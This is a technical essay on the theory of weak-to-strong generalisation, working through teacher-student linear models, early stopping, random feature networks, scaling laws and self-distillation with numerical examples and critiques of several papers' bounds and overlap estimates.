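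For Gaussian features, the student's variance follows in four steps.

1. **The noise enters the teacher's weights.** In each rescaled direction, the teacher's weight picks up a random error whose square averages σ²/(n − d_w − 1). There are d_w directions, so the teacher's variance is σ²d_w/(n − d_w − 1). The "− d_w" is there because a teacher with almost as many directions as labels fits much of the noise.
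2. **The weight errors become label errors.** The teacher labels N inputs, which turns its weight errors into a list of N errors. The student keeps only the projection of this list onto the lists it can produce itself, which form a flat set with d_s dimensions.
3. **The shared part survives.** Split each teacher direction into a part inside the student's subspace and a part perpendicular to it. The squared lengths of the inside parts add up to the overlap. The student can reproduce these errors exactly, so the projection keeps them all.
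4. **The rest mostly averages out.** The squared lengths of the perpendicular parts add up to d_w − overlap. These parts are uncorrelated with everything the student can express, and for Gaussian features this makes them independent of it. To the student they are coin tosses. Projecting a list of N independent random numbers onto d_s dimensions keeps, on average, a fraction d_s/N of its squared length.

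Adding the two parts gives

student's variance = σ²/(n − d_w − 1) × [overlap + (d_s/N) × (d_w − overlap)].

Compared with the teacher's variance, the student removes a fraction

(1 − overlap/d_w) × (1 − d_s/N).

The first factor is the share of the teacher's noise that the student cannot copy. It is the same for any N and would also follow from the projection account. The second factor accounts for the error added by having a finite number of pseudo-labels. In the toy case, d_w is 2 and the overlap is 1, so with unlimited pseudo-labels the tone-only student removes half of the variance, which matches the average errors of 0.25 and 0.125 found earlier.

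**Bias.** Let ρ_w and ρ_s be the lowest squared errors that any weights on the teacher's and the student's features could achieve. Without noise, the teacher's error is ρ_w × [1 + d_w/(n − d_w − 1)], because a teacher with few labels also mistakes what it can't express for patterns it can. The student projects the teacher's predictions. Projection can't lengthen the list of errors, but the student also misses whatever part of the truth its own features can't express. So

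student's bias ≤ teacher's bias + ρ_s.

This bound allows the student's bias to exceed its teacher's, so the theorem guarantees a gain only when the variance the student removes is larger than ρ_s.

The theorem measures the student's error against the true values on the N inputs that the teacher labelled, not on new inputs. For new Gaussian inputs, the standard least-squares calculation replaces d_s/N with d_s/(N − d_s − 1). The difference is negligible only when N is much larger than d_s.

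The result also assumes Gaussian features. Dong and colleagues extend it to other features, as an upper bound that holds up to a constant, but their proof seems to have a gap. It still treats uncorrelated parts as independent, which isn't true in general. Suppose the student's only feature is a Gaussian number x and the teacher has an extra feature proportional to x² − 1. The two are uncorrelated, but x determines the teacher's extra feature. With many pseudo-labels, the student then keeps about five times as much of the teacher's noise in that direction as the formula gives. That noise still shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so the main conclusion probably still holds.

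### A worked case

Suppose the teacher has 200 directions, the student has 100, and the noise variance is 0.01. There are 300 true labels and 10,000 pseudo-labels.

| Model | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 0.01 × 200 / 99 | 0.0202 |
| Student, overlap 10 | 0.01 × (10 + 1.9) / 99 | 0.0012 |
| Student, overlap 90 | 0.01 × (90 + 1.1) / 99 | 0.0092 |
| Strong baseline | 0.01 × 100 / 199 | 0.0050 |
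| Strong ceiling | 0.01 × 100 / 10,300 | 0.0001 |

Ignoring bias, PGR is 0.95 with an overlap of 10 and 0.55 with an overlap of 90. Both students beat their teacher comfortably, but only the one with an overlap of 10 beats the strong baseline, so with an overlap of 90 it would be better to train the strong model directly on the 300 true labels. More pseudo-labels wouldn't change this, because even an unlimited number would only reduce the student's variance from 0.0092 to 0.0091.

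The low-overlap student can beat the baseline even though both have the same features and all their information about the labels comes from the same 300 examples. The baseline fits the noise in those labels with all 100 of its directions. When the teacher fits the labels instead, most of the noise ends up in directions that the student doesn't have.

### When the student should fail to gain

If the student's directions include all of the teacher's, the overlap equals d_w and the student removes none of the variance, as happened with the student that had both tone and length. This can't happen when d_s is smaller than d_w. In the worked case, even if all 100 of the student's directions lay inside the teacher's 200, the student would still remove about half of the variance. On this account, a strong model is useful partly because it needs fewer directions.

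Too few pseudo-labels can also eliminate the gain on new inputs, even if it remains on the labelled ones. With an overlap of 10 and 150 pseudo-labels, the theorem gives the student a variance of 0.0138 on the labelled inputs, below the teacher's 0.0202. On new inputs, the student's variance would be 0.0402, twice the teacher's. For the student's variance on new inputs to be lower than the teacher's, the number of pseudo-labels N has to exceed 2d_s + 1, which is 201 here.

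The averaging doesn't help with bias either. Suppose that ρ_w is 0.0003 and ρ_s is 0.0001 in the worked case, with an overlap of 10:

| True labels | Teacher's error | Student's error, at most | Strong baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 211 | 22 | 52 |
| 3,000 | 10.4 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 2.0 |

(Errors are in ten-thousandths and include both bias and variance.)

With 300 true labels, almost all of the teacher's error is noise, and the student removes most of it. By 10,000, little noise is left to remove, and the student may still have the teacher's bias, which the baseline never had. The ratio of the baseline's error to the student's bound is 2.3 at 300 labels, peaks at about 2.7 a little above 400, and drops below 1 at around 3,000. Dong and colleagues prove a looser bound with the same rise and fall. They also show that the PGR they can guarantee falls as true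 labels are added, because the teacher improves and leaves less to recover.

So weak supervision is most useful when true labels are few and noisy. That is reassuring if the labels come from a small number of expensive experts, but much less so if the experts all miss the same things.

### Features without a sharp cut-off

Real features don't have exactly 100 or 200 directions. Their variances fall off gradually, and a ridge penalty is a softer way to ignore the small ones. For this case, Dong and colleagues measure the overlap by tr(Σ_s Σ_w), where Σ_s and Σ_w are the two covariance matrices and tr adds up the entries on the diagonal. It is large when both models have high variance in the same directions. With the best choice of penalties, their bound on the student's error is

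3 × [σ² ϱ_w ϱ_s × C / (64 (1 − √η)² n)]^(1/3),

C = tr(Σ_s Σ_w) + [tr(Σ_s Σ_w) + tr(Σ_s) tr(Σ_w)] / N.

Here ϱ_w is larger when the truth depends on directions in which the teacher has little variance, and ϱ_s is the same measure for the student. The ratio η is the number of features divided by the number of true labels.

This theorem has been corrected since Dong and colleagues presented it at the ICML conference in 2025, when the bound had n × N where it now has n. Under the earlier bound, pseudo-labels would have been as good as true labels for reducing the error, and a teacher trained on a few examples could have produced a nearly perfect student. That was hard to reconcile with the theorem for the ridgeless case, where noise in the shared directions never averages out. In the corrected bound, a larger N shrinks only the second part of C. Halving the rest takes eight times as many true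 labels, because of the cube root.

The bound also requires η < 1, so there must be more true labels than features. This is realistic when researchers train only the last layer, but not when they fine-tune millions of weights on a few thousand examples.

### What the experiments found

Dong and colleagues first tested the formulas on synthetic data with Gaussian features, 100 student directions and 200 teacher directions. The measured errors closely followed the predictions. With noise of 0.01 and an overlap of 10, the student beat both its teacher and the strong baseline when n was moderate and N was large. As n grew, the baseline overtook the student. With an overlap of 90, the student beat its teacher but not the baseline. When they cut the noise to 0.0004, about the size of the bias, the student sometimes failed to beat its teacher.

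These tests confirm the algebra, but they are a poor model of two capable systems. The true function depends on 300 directions, whose variances are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The student has directions 1 to 100. With an overlap of 10, the teacher has directions 91 to 290, so it lacks the 90 with the highest variance. On average, the ten shared directions carry less than 2% of the signal, and the student can learn nothing else from this teacher, however much data it gets.

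The approximation errors are still small compared with the noise, as the theorem requires, but only because the whole signal is small. By my calculation from the stated set-up, the signal's variance is about 0.0003, so predicting zero for every input would give an error of about 0.0003. The low-overlap student in the worked case has a variance of 0.0012, so it is much better than its teacher but worse than a model that always predicts zero.

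The tests on real data used a different student for each task:

| Task | Student | Teachers | What they trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace: estimate a person's age from a photograph | CLIP-B32 | Five ResNets | Last layer |
| ColoredMNIST: tell coloured digits 0–4 from 5–9 | DINOv2-S14 | Four ResNets | Last layer |
| SST-2: judge the sentiment of phrases from film reviews | Electra | Four small BERT models | All weights |

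On UTKFace, which has 20,000 training images and 3,708 test images, students generally beat their teachers once both n and N were large enough. PGR and the outperforming ratio fell as true labels were added, and extra pseudo-labels helped less and less. The student's error kept falling in both cases, but more slowly than the errors of the models trained on true labels. With enough true labels, the strong baseline could beat the student. These results fit the theory and, unlike the theorem, concern images the student had not trained on.

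The gains were also larger with the three big ResNets, whose intrinsic dimensions of 522 to 615 exceed the student's 443, than with the two small ones, at 194 and 150. The student is therefore not always the model with fewer dimensions, even when it is clearly the stronger one. (For these image models, Dong and colleagues defined the intrinsic dimension as the number of directions that hold 99% of the variance of the features.)

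The SST-2 experiment comes closest to the original work of Burns and colleagues, because it fine-tunes whole language models. It also uses their confidence term, whereas the theorem assumes that the student only fits its pseudo-labels. The student had an intrinsic dimension of 700, measured by the method of Aghajanyan and colleagues, and its teachers had between 4,000 and 8,500.

### The overlap estimates are what chance would give

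Dong and colleagues report that PGR was higher on all three tasks when the overlap was smaller relative to d_w. However, their overlap estimates don't seem to be informative. If they were, this result would be the best evidence for the theory.

Two random subspaces with d_s and d_w dimensions, inside a space with D dimensions, have an average overlap of d_s × d_w / D. For UTKFace, this simple formula reproduces every reported overlap if D is the smaller of the two models' feature counts. CLIP-B32 has 768 features and an intrinsic dimension of 443, so for ResNet18 the formula gives 443 × 194 / 512 = 167.9:

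| Teacher | Features | Intrinsic dimension | Reported overlap | Chance formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 194 | 167.64 | 167.9 |
| ResNet34 | 512 | 150 | 129.97 | 129.8 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 522 | 301.06 | 301.1 |
| ResNet101 | 2,048 | 615 | 354.52 | 354.7 |
| ResNet152 | 2,048 | 589 | 339.90 | 339.7 |

(The last column is a calculation from the paper's own figures, not a result that the paper reports.)

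The match results from how the overlap is estimated. A ResNet might represent an image with 512 numbers and CLIP with 768, and the first number in one list doesn't correspond to the first in the other. To compare the two subspaces, Dong and colleagues connect them through a random rotation, which destroys any real alignment between the models. Putting such a rotation between CLIP-B32 and an exact copy of itself would reduce the estimated overlap from 443 to about 256.

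The ColoredMNIST estimates fit the same formula if D is the larger feature count. The reported overlaps are 6.23, 7.07, 1.74 and 1.88, close to the 6.40, 6.95, 1.65 and 1.75 expected by chance. In the other experiment, D was the smaller count, which suggests that the two experiments scaled the rotation differently.

For SST-2, each feature is the sensitivity of the model's output to one weight. Dong and colleagues sampled the same number of weights from each model, but a given position in one model's feature list does not correspond to the same position in the other's. The overlaps they report are all within a factor of about 1.4 of chance.

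If the overlap is at chance level, the overlap relative to d_w is d_s/D. On UTKFace, this is 0.87 for both ResNets with 512 features and 0.58 for all three with 2,048, whatever the models have learned. In that case, comparing teachers by relative overlap only compares narrow networks with wide ones. Wide and narrow ResNets also differ in depth, and on UTKFace in intrinsic dimension, so any of these could explain the differences in PGR.

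None of this counts against the theorem, but these experiments don't test its most distinctive prediction, that a student gains more from a teacher whose features overlap less with its own. Dong and colleagues do cite separate work in which students gained less from more similar teachers.

A better estimate of the overlap seems feasible. In the theory, the overlap is a sum of squared correlations between the two models' rescaled directions, and one can compute these without any rotation by running both models on the same images. With UTKFace's 23,708 images, unrelated features would give ResNet18 and CLIP-B32 an overlap of only about 4, so an overlap well above that would be easy to detect.

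### Adding noise on purpose

The label-noise tests are the best evidence for the account on real data because they don't depend on the overlap estimates. Dong and colleagues added random errors to the ages in the UTKFace training labels and randomly flipped training labels on the other two tasks, up to 30% of them on SST-2. In all three cases, more noise led to a higher PGR and a higher outperforming ratio.

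If students average out noise, their gain over the teacher should grow as random label noise is added. The noise makes the teacher worse, but much of the error it adds is variance, which the student can remove. If the gain came only from what the teacher's features can't express, there would be no obvious reason for it to grow with this noise.

The tests support variance reduction in general more strongly than they support this formula. A ridge penalty also removes variance, as the toy student with both features showed, even when the overlap is complete.

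They also don't show how much of an ordinary teacher's error is noise. In a later talk, Dong points out that Burns and colleagues found larger gains on easier tasks, where both models should have little bias. This is suggestive, but a strong model is also more likely to know the answers to easy tasks from pre-training. Xu and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they got better results by averaging several teachers. Averaging reduces variance but leaves shared bias, so at least some of the error of those language-model teachers was noise.

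Dong has since extended the analysis to data with misleading correlations, and lists training that changes the features themselves as future work. If fine-tuning gives a language model student new feature directions, d_s and the overlap can both change as it learns, and the formula no longer determines how much noise it will keep.

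## What does early stopping contribute, and how large can the improvement be?

The student in Dong and colleagues' theory avoids much of its teacher's noise because it lacks the directions that carry that noise. A student that has all of its teacher's directions can get much the same benefit if training stops before it has learned some of them. Gradient descent learns high-variance directions faster than low-variance ones, so a student stopped at the right moment has learned the signal but little of the teacher's error in low-variance directions.

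### Learning some directions before others

Take a linear student that starts with zero weights and has unlimited pseudo-labels. In each principal direction, gradient descent with small steps pulls the student's weight towards the teacher's at a rate proportional to the direction's variance. After a training time t,

student's weight = teacher's weight × (1 − e^(−variance × t)).

In the review-scoring example, tone has variance 9, length has variance 1, and the right weights are (1, 0). The teacher's weights are (1, 0.5). The formula gives:

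| Training time | Weight on tone | Weight on length | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 1.490 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.254 |
| 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.034 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.226 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 |

The student overtakes its teacher just after time 0.2 and does best at about 0.4, where PGR is 0.86. After that it has nothing left to learn about tone, and further training only copies the teacher's mistake about length.

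Early stopping does better here than a ridge penalty, which can't get the error below 0.13. A ridge student that keeps 97% of the teacher's weight on tone must also keep 80% of the weight on length, while the early-stopped student keeps only 33%.

Early stopping helps with this teacher because its error is in the weight on length. Two of the four equally likely teachers in the example give tone the wrong weight instead, and a student stopped early still learns nearly all of that error. Averaged over the four teachers, the student's error at time 0.4 is 0.14, compared with 0.25 for the teachers and 0.125 for a student that has no length feature.

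Early stopping does harm when the signal has low variance and the mistake has high variance. Suppose the true score were equal to length, and the teacher had the right weight on length but also a weight of 0.17 on tone. Its squared error would again be 0.25. The student would learn the mistake before the signal and would be worse than its teacher at every stopping time.

### When the student is only wider

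*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this filter is enough to produce weak-to-strong generalisation when the student's only advantage is size. The teacher and student are both *random feature networks*, which have one layer of hidden units with fixed random weights. These units serve as the features, and training adjusts only the output weights. The teacher has few hidden units and the student has a great many. Neither is pre-trained.

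The teacher learns from unlimited true labels without noise, so its only limitation is its small number of units. The student is wide enough to copy the teacher exactly, and it does if it trains long enough. The projection account therefore predicts no gain, and any gain must come from stopping early.

In a rough picture of the mechanism, each random unit responds to a mixture of simple and complicated patterns in the input. When the true function is simple, the teacher has to combine its units so that the complicated patterns cancel out. With few units they don't cancel completely, and what remains becomes error in the teacher's predictions. These patterns have low variance in the wide student's features, so the student learns them late.

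Let L be the teacher's squared error, on a scale where predicting zero for every input gives an error of 1. Medvedev and colleagues show that if training stops at the right time, a student can reach an error of order L^1.49 in networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. This result relies on *Gaussian universality*, the assumption that the random features behave like Gaussian ones with the same covariance. For linear networks, whose hidden units pass on a weighted sum of the inputs, the student's error can be of order L².

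| Teacher's error | Student's error, power 1.49 | PGR | Student's error, power 2 | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.0010 | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.000034 | 0.97 | 0.000001 | 0.999 |

(The table ignores constant factors and assumes a ceiling with no error.)

With a quadratic gain, a teacher with 1% error produces a student with 0.01% error. PGR rises as the teacher improves, whereas Dong and colleagues' guaranteed PGR falls, because a better teacher here has more units rather than more true labels, and the student can filter out its remaining mistakes.

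### Why the gain stops at the square

Medvedev and colleagues also prove that the student's error cannot fall below ¾L², no matter when training stops. This holds for every ground truth and every choice of random features in their set-up.

The limit is easiest to see when the truth lies along a single direction of the student's features. Because the teacher trained perfectly, its predictions are the projection of the truth onto its own features. A projection is shorter than the original, and here the teacher predicts

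(1 − L) × truth + remainder,

where the remainder is uncorrelated with the truth and has an average square of L(1 − L). If L is 0.1, the teacher predicts 0.9 times the truth plus a remainder of size 0.09. Its error of 0.1 consists of 0.01 because its predictions are too small and 0.09 from the remainder. A perfectly timed student gets rid of the remainder, but its predictions are still too small, so its error is 0.01, or L².

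The student can't correct the shrinkage because early stopping multiplies each of the teacher's weights by a number between 0 and 1, which can reduce a component of the teacher's predictions but never enlarge it.

The general bound follows from the same fact. Treat predictions as points in space again, with the point 0 for a model that always predicts zero. If every component of the student is between 0 and the teacher's component, the student must lie inside the ball that has the line from 0 to the teacher as its diameter. The squared distance from the truth to the nearest point of that ball is

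[(√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L)) / 2]².

This is close to L² when L is small, and it is never less than ¾L². For L = 0.1 it equals 0.0092.

A chain of students is subject to the same limit. If one early-stopped student teaches another with the same features, the second round of training multiplies each component by another number between 0 and 1, so the last student is still inside the ball defined by the original teacher.

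In the single-direction case, however, dividing the student's predictions by 0.9 would overcome this limit by removing the error completely. In principle, one clean true label would be enough to find this factor. Shrinkage also doesn't change yes-or-no answers, so the limit doesn't conflict with Wu and Sahai's classification theorem.

The quadratic limit also depends on the teacher being perfectly trained. Suppose that in the review example length had variance 0.01 and noisy labels had led the teacher to give it a weight of 5. The teacher's error would still be 0.25, but the student could learn tone almost completely before it learned anything about length. At the best stopping time its error would be about 0.00002, compared with about 0.005 for the quadratic limit if it applied. The student's error can fall below the limit because this teacher's weight on tone is exactly right, so the student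 doesn't inherit any shrinkage.

### How exact does the timing have to be?

In October 2026, Oliveira and Paquette closed the gap between L^1.49 and L² for ReLU networks. Their paper, *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, shows that a ReLU student can attain the quadratic rate, again assuming Gaussian universality. It also derives formulas for the student's error at any stopping time, which show how much a badly timed stop would increase that error.

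The student's error is the sum of a bias, which falls during training, and a variance, which rises. The variance comes from the random draw of the teacher's hidden units, not from noise in its labels. The total error starts at 1, because the student initially predicts zero, and reaches L after unlimited training, because the student has then become a copy of its teacher. The best stopping point lies in between, roughly where the variance equals the bias.

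Their inputs are points on a sphere in d dimensions. Any function on the sphere is a sum of patterns called spherical harmonics, which have degrees, much as a sound is a sum of pure tones with different frequencies. A degree-one pattern is a weighted sum of the coordinates, and a degree-two pattern also involves products of two coordinates. The variance of the student's features falls by a factor of about d with each degree, so the student needs about d times as long to learn the next degree up. (ReLU features contain no odd degrees above one.)

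If the teacher has d^α units and the truth is a pattern of degree k, the teacher can learn it only when α is greater than k. Its error is then about d^−(α − k). Take d = 10, a truth of degree 2 and a teacher with 10⁵ units, which has an error of about 0.001:

| The student stops after learning | Relative training time | Student's error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 1 | 1 | about 1 | It hasn't learned the truth |
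| Degree 2 | 10 | 0.000001 | Quadratic gain |
| Degree 4 | 1,000 | 0.00001 | Smaller gain, L^(5/3) |
| Degree 6 | 100,000 | 0.001 | No gain beyond a constant factor |

(These are orders of magnitude calculated from the paper's exponents, which strictly apply only as d grows. They leave out constants and logarithms.)

Training for 100 times too long still gives a student that is 100 times better than its teacher. Stopping ten times too early gives a useless one. In general, the gain stays quadratic until the student learns degrees above (α + k)/2, and it disappears once the student reaches degree α, where most of the teacher's leftover patterns are. A teacher with plenty of spare capacity therefore leaves a wide window for stopping. (Another bound in the paper implies a quadratic gain for every stop before degree α. That conflicts with the degree-4 row, but the paper's own error formula supports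 the row.)

Oliveira and Paquette show that quadratic gains are less common when the truth mixes patterns of different degrees. In one of their examples, the teacher has d³ units and the truth is mostly of degree 2, with a degree-4 part that makes up about 1/d of its variance. The teacher learns the degree-2 part but almost nothing of the degree-4 part, so its error is about 1/d. Early stopping can reduce the student's error on the degree-2 part. But the student can't learn a degree-4 pattern that is almost absent from the teacher's labels, so its error is also about 1/d at best.

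With d⁵ units, the teacher can learn both parts. Suppose the degree-4 part makes up about d^−5 of the variance. By the time the student has learned it, the student has also copied some of the teacher's degree-4 errors about the main part, which adds about d^−5 to its error. Stopping earlier also adds about d^−5, because the student misses the degree-4 part. The teacher's error L is about d^−3, so the best possible student error is about L^(5/3), whereas either part alone would have allowed a quadratic improvement.

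In simulations with 8, 16 and 28 dimensions, the errors of sampled networks closely followed the formulas. But Oliveira and Paquette haven't proved that the formulas describe real ReLU features, and their student is infinitely wide. All these networks have fixed features, so the order in which they learn patterns can't change during training, whereas it might in a fine-tuned language model.

### Does the student's error fall faster with more data?

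A quadratic gain changes how the error scales with the size of the teacher, but for people who have to collect labels, how it scales with the number of labels matters more. Errors often follow a *scaling law*, falling in proportion to n^−γ, where n is the number of true labels. With an exponent γ of 0.5, halving the error takes four times as many labels, and with an exponent of 1 it takes twice as many. A student whose error is always half its teacher's has the same exponent as the teacher, while a student with a higher exponent improves on its teacher by a larger factor as n grows.

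Two papers from 2026 find that a teacher's labels can improve the exponent, which seems to contradict the finding in *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2024) that they can't.

Ildiz and colleagues study a student that has more features than training examples and fits its labels exactly by minimum-norm interpolation. They find that this student performs better when trained on labels from the teacher best suited to it than when trained on the same number of true labels.

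The review example shows how this can happen. Suppose the true score is tone plus half of length, so the right weights are (1, 0.5), and the student gets a single label, for either (3, 1) or (3, −1). Its average squared error depends on who supplies the label:

| Source of the label | Weights behind the label | Student's average error |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | (1, 0.5) | 0.59 |
| A teacher that ignores length | (1, 0) | 0.43 |
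| The best possible teacher | (1.10, 0.06) | 0.36 |

A single label doesn't determine how much of the score comes from length. The student divides any label between length and tone in fixed proportions, so the part of the score that comes from length mostly distorts its weight on tone. The student does better if the teacher leaves that part out. Minimum-norm interpolation also makes the weight on tone about 10% too small on average, so it helps if the teacher exaggerates tone.

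Ildiz and colleagues prove that, in general, the best teacher amplifies the true weights in high-variance directions and shrinks them in low-variance ones. When the variances fall off as a power law, the best teacher concentrates on fewer directions as the number of examples shrinks. A small model that lacks the low-variance features might therefore be a good teacher for a student with little data. But under the same power-law assumption, even the best teacher improves the student's error only by a constant factor, and the scaling exponent is the same as with true labels.

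A student can beat the strong ceiling and still do worse than its teacher. In the example, this happens with the teacher that ignores length, which has an error of 0.25 while its student has an error of 0.43. Calculating the weights of the best possible teacher also requires knowing the truth, which nobody does in practice.

**Regularised students.** Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, compare the student with its teacher instead. Both are random feature models trained on limited data with a ridge penalty. (This is a different Wu from Wu and Sahai's.)

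In this setup, a model's error depends largely on how many directions it fits. Suppose the features' variances fall like 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and that fitting only the top K directions leaves an error of K^−2. With n labels, label noise adds an error of about K/n. For a million labels, the best K is about 100, where both errors are about 0.0001.

A teacher with far too small a penalty fits about as many directions as it has labels. Its noise term then stays around 1 however many labels it gets, so its error doesn't fall. But if a student learns from a million of this teacher's pseudo-labels, with a penalty that limits it to about 100 directions, its error is about 0.0001. This matches the *minimax* rate, which has the best exponent that any method can guarantee from n true labels. The student's error is lower because most of the teacher's noise lies in directions that the student's penalty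 suppresses.

Wu and colleagues find that when noise dominates the teacher's error, a student with a suitable penalty, size and number of pseudo-labels can always improve the exponent in this way. The improvement depends on the student fitting fewer directions than its teacher, so "strong" here means better regularised rather than larger. If the number of pseudo-labels is extremely large, the penalty no longer affects the exponent, and the student needs to have fewer features than its teacher.

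The student can also reduce its teacher's bias, even if the true labels contain no noise. This takes a student with more features than its teacher and a truth that depends strongly on the high-variance directions. With the same variances and a smoother truth, the paper's formulas give the following case for 100,000 true labels and equally many pseudo-labels:

| Model | Random features | Directions fitted | Error |
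|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 32 | 32 | 0.001 |
| Strong student | 1,000 | 10 | 0.0001 |

(The errors ignore constant factors. The teacher's exponent is 0.6 and the student's is 0.8.)

Most of this teacher's error comes from the random draw of its 32 features. This looks like the same kind of error that Medvedev and colleagues' student models filter out through early stopping, although the student here uses a ridge penalty instead.

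The best exponent a student can reach, however, is the same as that of a well-tuned teacher. The student can therefore improve on its teacher's exponent only if the teacher has the wrong penalty or too few features. A strong model trained directly on the n true labels would also reach the best exponent if it had the right penalty and enough features, so the student cannot beat that baseline's exponent.

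The exponents come from approximate formulas for the student's error. Wu and colleagues prove that the approximation is accurate enough in some cases where the error falls slowly, and they conjecture that it holds more widely. Their simulations with a linear model of 20,000 features agree closely with the exponents, both where the student is predicted to improve on its teacher's exponent and where it isn't. The error formulas also gave good results on MNIST digits, but that test didn't involve exponents.

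*What Makes a Strong Model?* reaches a similar conclusion for stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example. Both models use each of their training examples once, so stopping the student early means training it on fewer pseudo-labels. The paper assumes that both models can express the true function, and that this function lies entirely within a few high-variance directions.

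Suppose the true signal lies in just one direction, and both models' variances across directions fall like 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. A teacher trained on 10,000 true labels learns about 100 directions, 99 of which contain only noise, and has an error of about 0.01. The student copies the teacher's noise fully in the directions it has learned and only slightly in the rest. Training longer helps the student fit the signal but also makes it copy more noise. Its error is lowest, at around 0.0005, when it has learned two or three directions. The exponent at which error falls with the number of true labels rises from 0.5 for the teacher to 0.9 for the student, and PGR approaches 1 as that number grows. In the paper's synthetic tests, the student did best partway through training, and stopping early mattered most when the signal lay in few directions.

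This doesn't contradict the limit Wu and colleagues found, because the teacher isn't well tuned. If the teacher had learned only the one direction that matters, its error would have been about 0.0001, lower than the student's.

### Why the answers differ

Wu and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Ildiz and colleagues to regularisation. A penalty lets a student ignore its teacher's noise, which it can't do if it must fit every label. This explains part of the disagreement, but the papers also compare the student with different models. Ildiz and colleagues compare it with the same model trained on true labels, and Wu and colleagues compare it with its teacher. Their results are consistent when the comparison is with a model trained on true labels. Wu and colleagues' students match the exponent of a well-tuned model trained on the teacher's true labels, but never exceed it.

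The quadratic gain isn't a counterexample either. It holds as the teacher gets wider and is trained on unlimited clean, true labels, and a strong model trained on those same labels would have no error.

For someone with a fixed set of true labels, early stopping can therefore compensate for a teacher that fits too many directions or has too few features. But training has to stop at the right time, and in the experiments of Burns and colleagues, most of the benefit of early stopping depended on using true labels to choose that time. Anyone with true labels to spare could instead use them to tune the teacher, or to train and tune the strong model directly.

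## Can a student improve on a teacher of the same capacity?

Early stopping and ridge penalties can be used on a student no larger than its teacher, so some of the gains in the simplified models may come from training a second time and have little to do with the student's strength. Giving both models the same features is a good way to test this.

### Retraining a model on its own predictions

Researchers used a similar method, *self-distillation*, before the term "weak-to-strong generalisation" existed. They train a model, then train a fresh copy of it on the first model's predictions. The copy often does better on held-out data, although the second round adds no new information about the task.

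*Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) gave the first theoretical explanation of how a student can improve on a teacher of the same capacity. It considers models that are sums of simple patterns, called basis functions, fitted with a penalty similar to a ridge penalty. Each round of retraining on the previous model's predictions limits the model to fewer of these patterns. A few rounds can therefore reduce overfitting, but further rounds lead to underfitting and worse predictions.

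The review-scoring example behaves in the same way. Take the teacher with weights (1, 0.5), where (1, 0) is correct, and let each new student learn from unlimited pseudo-labels with a ridge penalty of 0.25. Each round multiplies the weight on tone by 0.97 and the weight on length by 0.8:

| Rounds of retraining | Weight on tone | Weight on length | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the teacher) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
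| 1 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.128 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.122 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.174 |
| 7 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.285 |

Three rounds halve the error. By the seventh round, the student has lost so much of the weight on tone that it does worse than the original teacher.

Self-distillation differs somewhat from weak-to-strong training. Its teacher usually relabels the inputs it was trained on, and in some versions the student also sees the true labels.

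### Making up for a weak penalty

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) works out when a second round helps if the student learns only from pseudo-labels on fresh inputs. Both models use ridge regression on the same p features, which are Gaussian with variance 1. The teacher learns from n true labels with noise variance σ², and the student from N pseudo-labels. The true weights are random, and their squares add up to about 1, so predicting zero for every input gives an error of about 1.

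The best ridge penalty for this teacher is σ²p/n. The result depends on how the teacher's actual penalty λ compares with it:

- If λ is at or above the best value, the student can't beat the teacher, whatever penalty it uses.
- If λ is too small and there are more pseudo-labels than features, any sufficiently small positive penalty gives the student a gain.
- If λ is too small and there are fewer pseudo-labels than features, the student can gain only if λ is far enough below the best value. The student's own penalty then has to fall within a certain range.

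No student can improve on the best-tuned teacher, because with Gaussian weights and noise, ridge regression with the right penalty already makes the best predictions possible, on average, from those true labels, and further processing cannot add information.

For N below p, "far enough" means

(σ²p/n − λ) / √[(1 + p/n + λ)² − 4p/n] > 1 / [4r − 1 − 4√(r² − r)],

where r = p/N. The right-hand side rises from 1/3 when N is just below p towards 1 when N is much smaller. (The paper prints this condition with the inequality reversed and one sign changed, which contradicts its own formula for the student's error. The version here follows from that formula.) One of the paper's simulations has 500 features, 2,000 true labels, 416 pseudo-labels and σ² = 4. The best penalty is then 1, but the student can win only if the teacher's penalty is below about 0.33.

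More pseudo-labels make it easier. With 500 features, σ² = 1 and 2,000 labels of each kind, the formulas give:

| Model | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Teacher with no penalty | 0.333 |
| Its student, with the best penalty for the student | 0.263 |
| Teacher with the best penalty | 0.236 |

The student makes up for most of the teacher's mistake, but the result is still worse than if the teacher had not made it. Wu and colleagues found the same limit for scaling exponents.

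The student can get past this limit if it penalises the right directions. Moniri and Hassani use a penalty that is close to zero for weights along one special direction, which they assume was learned in pre-training, and heavy along the others. If that direction resembles the true weights, most of what the student learns along the other directions is noise, so penalising them heavily does little harm. If the direction's correlation with the true weights is 0.89 and pseudo-labels are unlimited, the student's error is 0.168, compared with 0.236 for the best-tuned teacher.

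This student has the same features and capacity as its teacher, but it is stronger in the sense that it has information about the answer that the teacher lacks.

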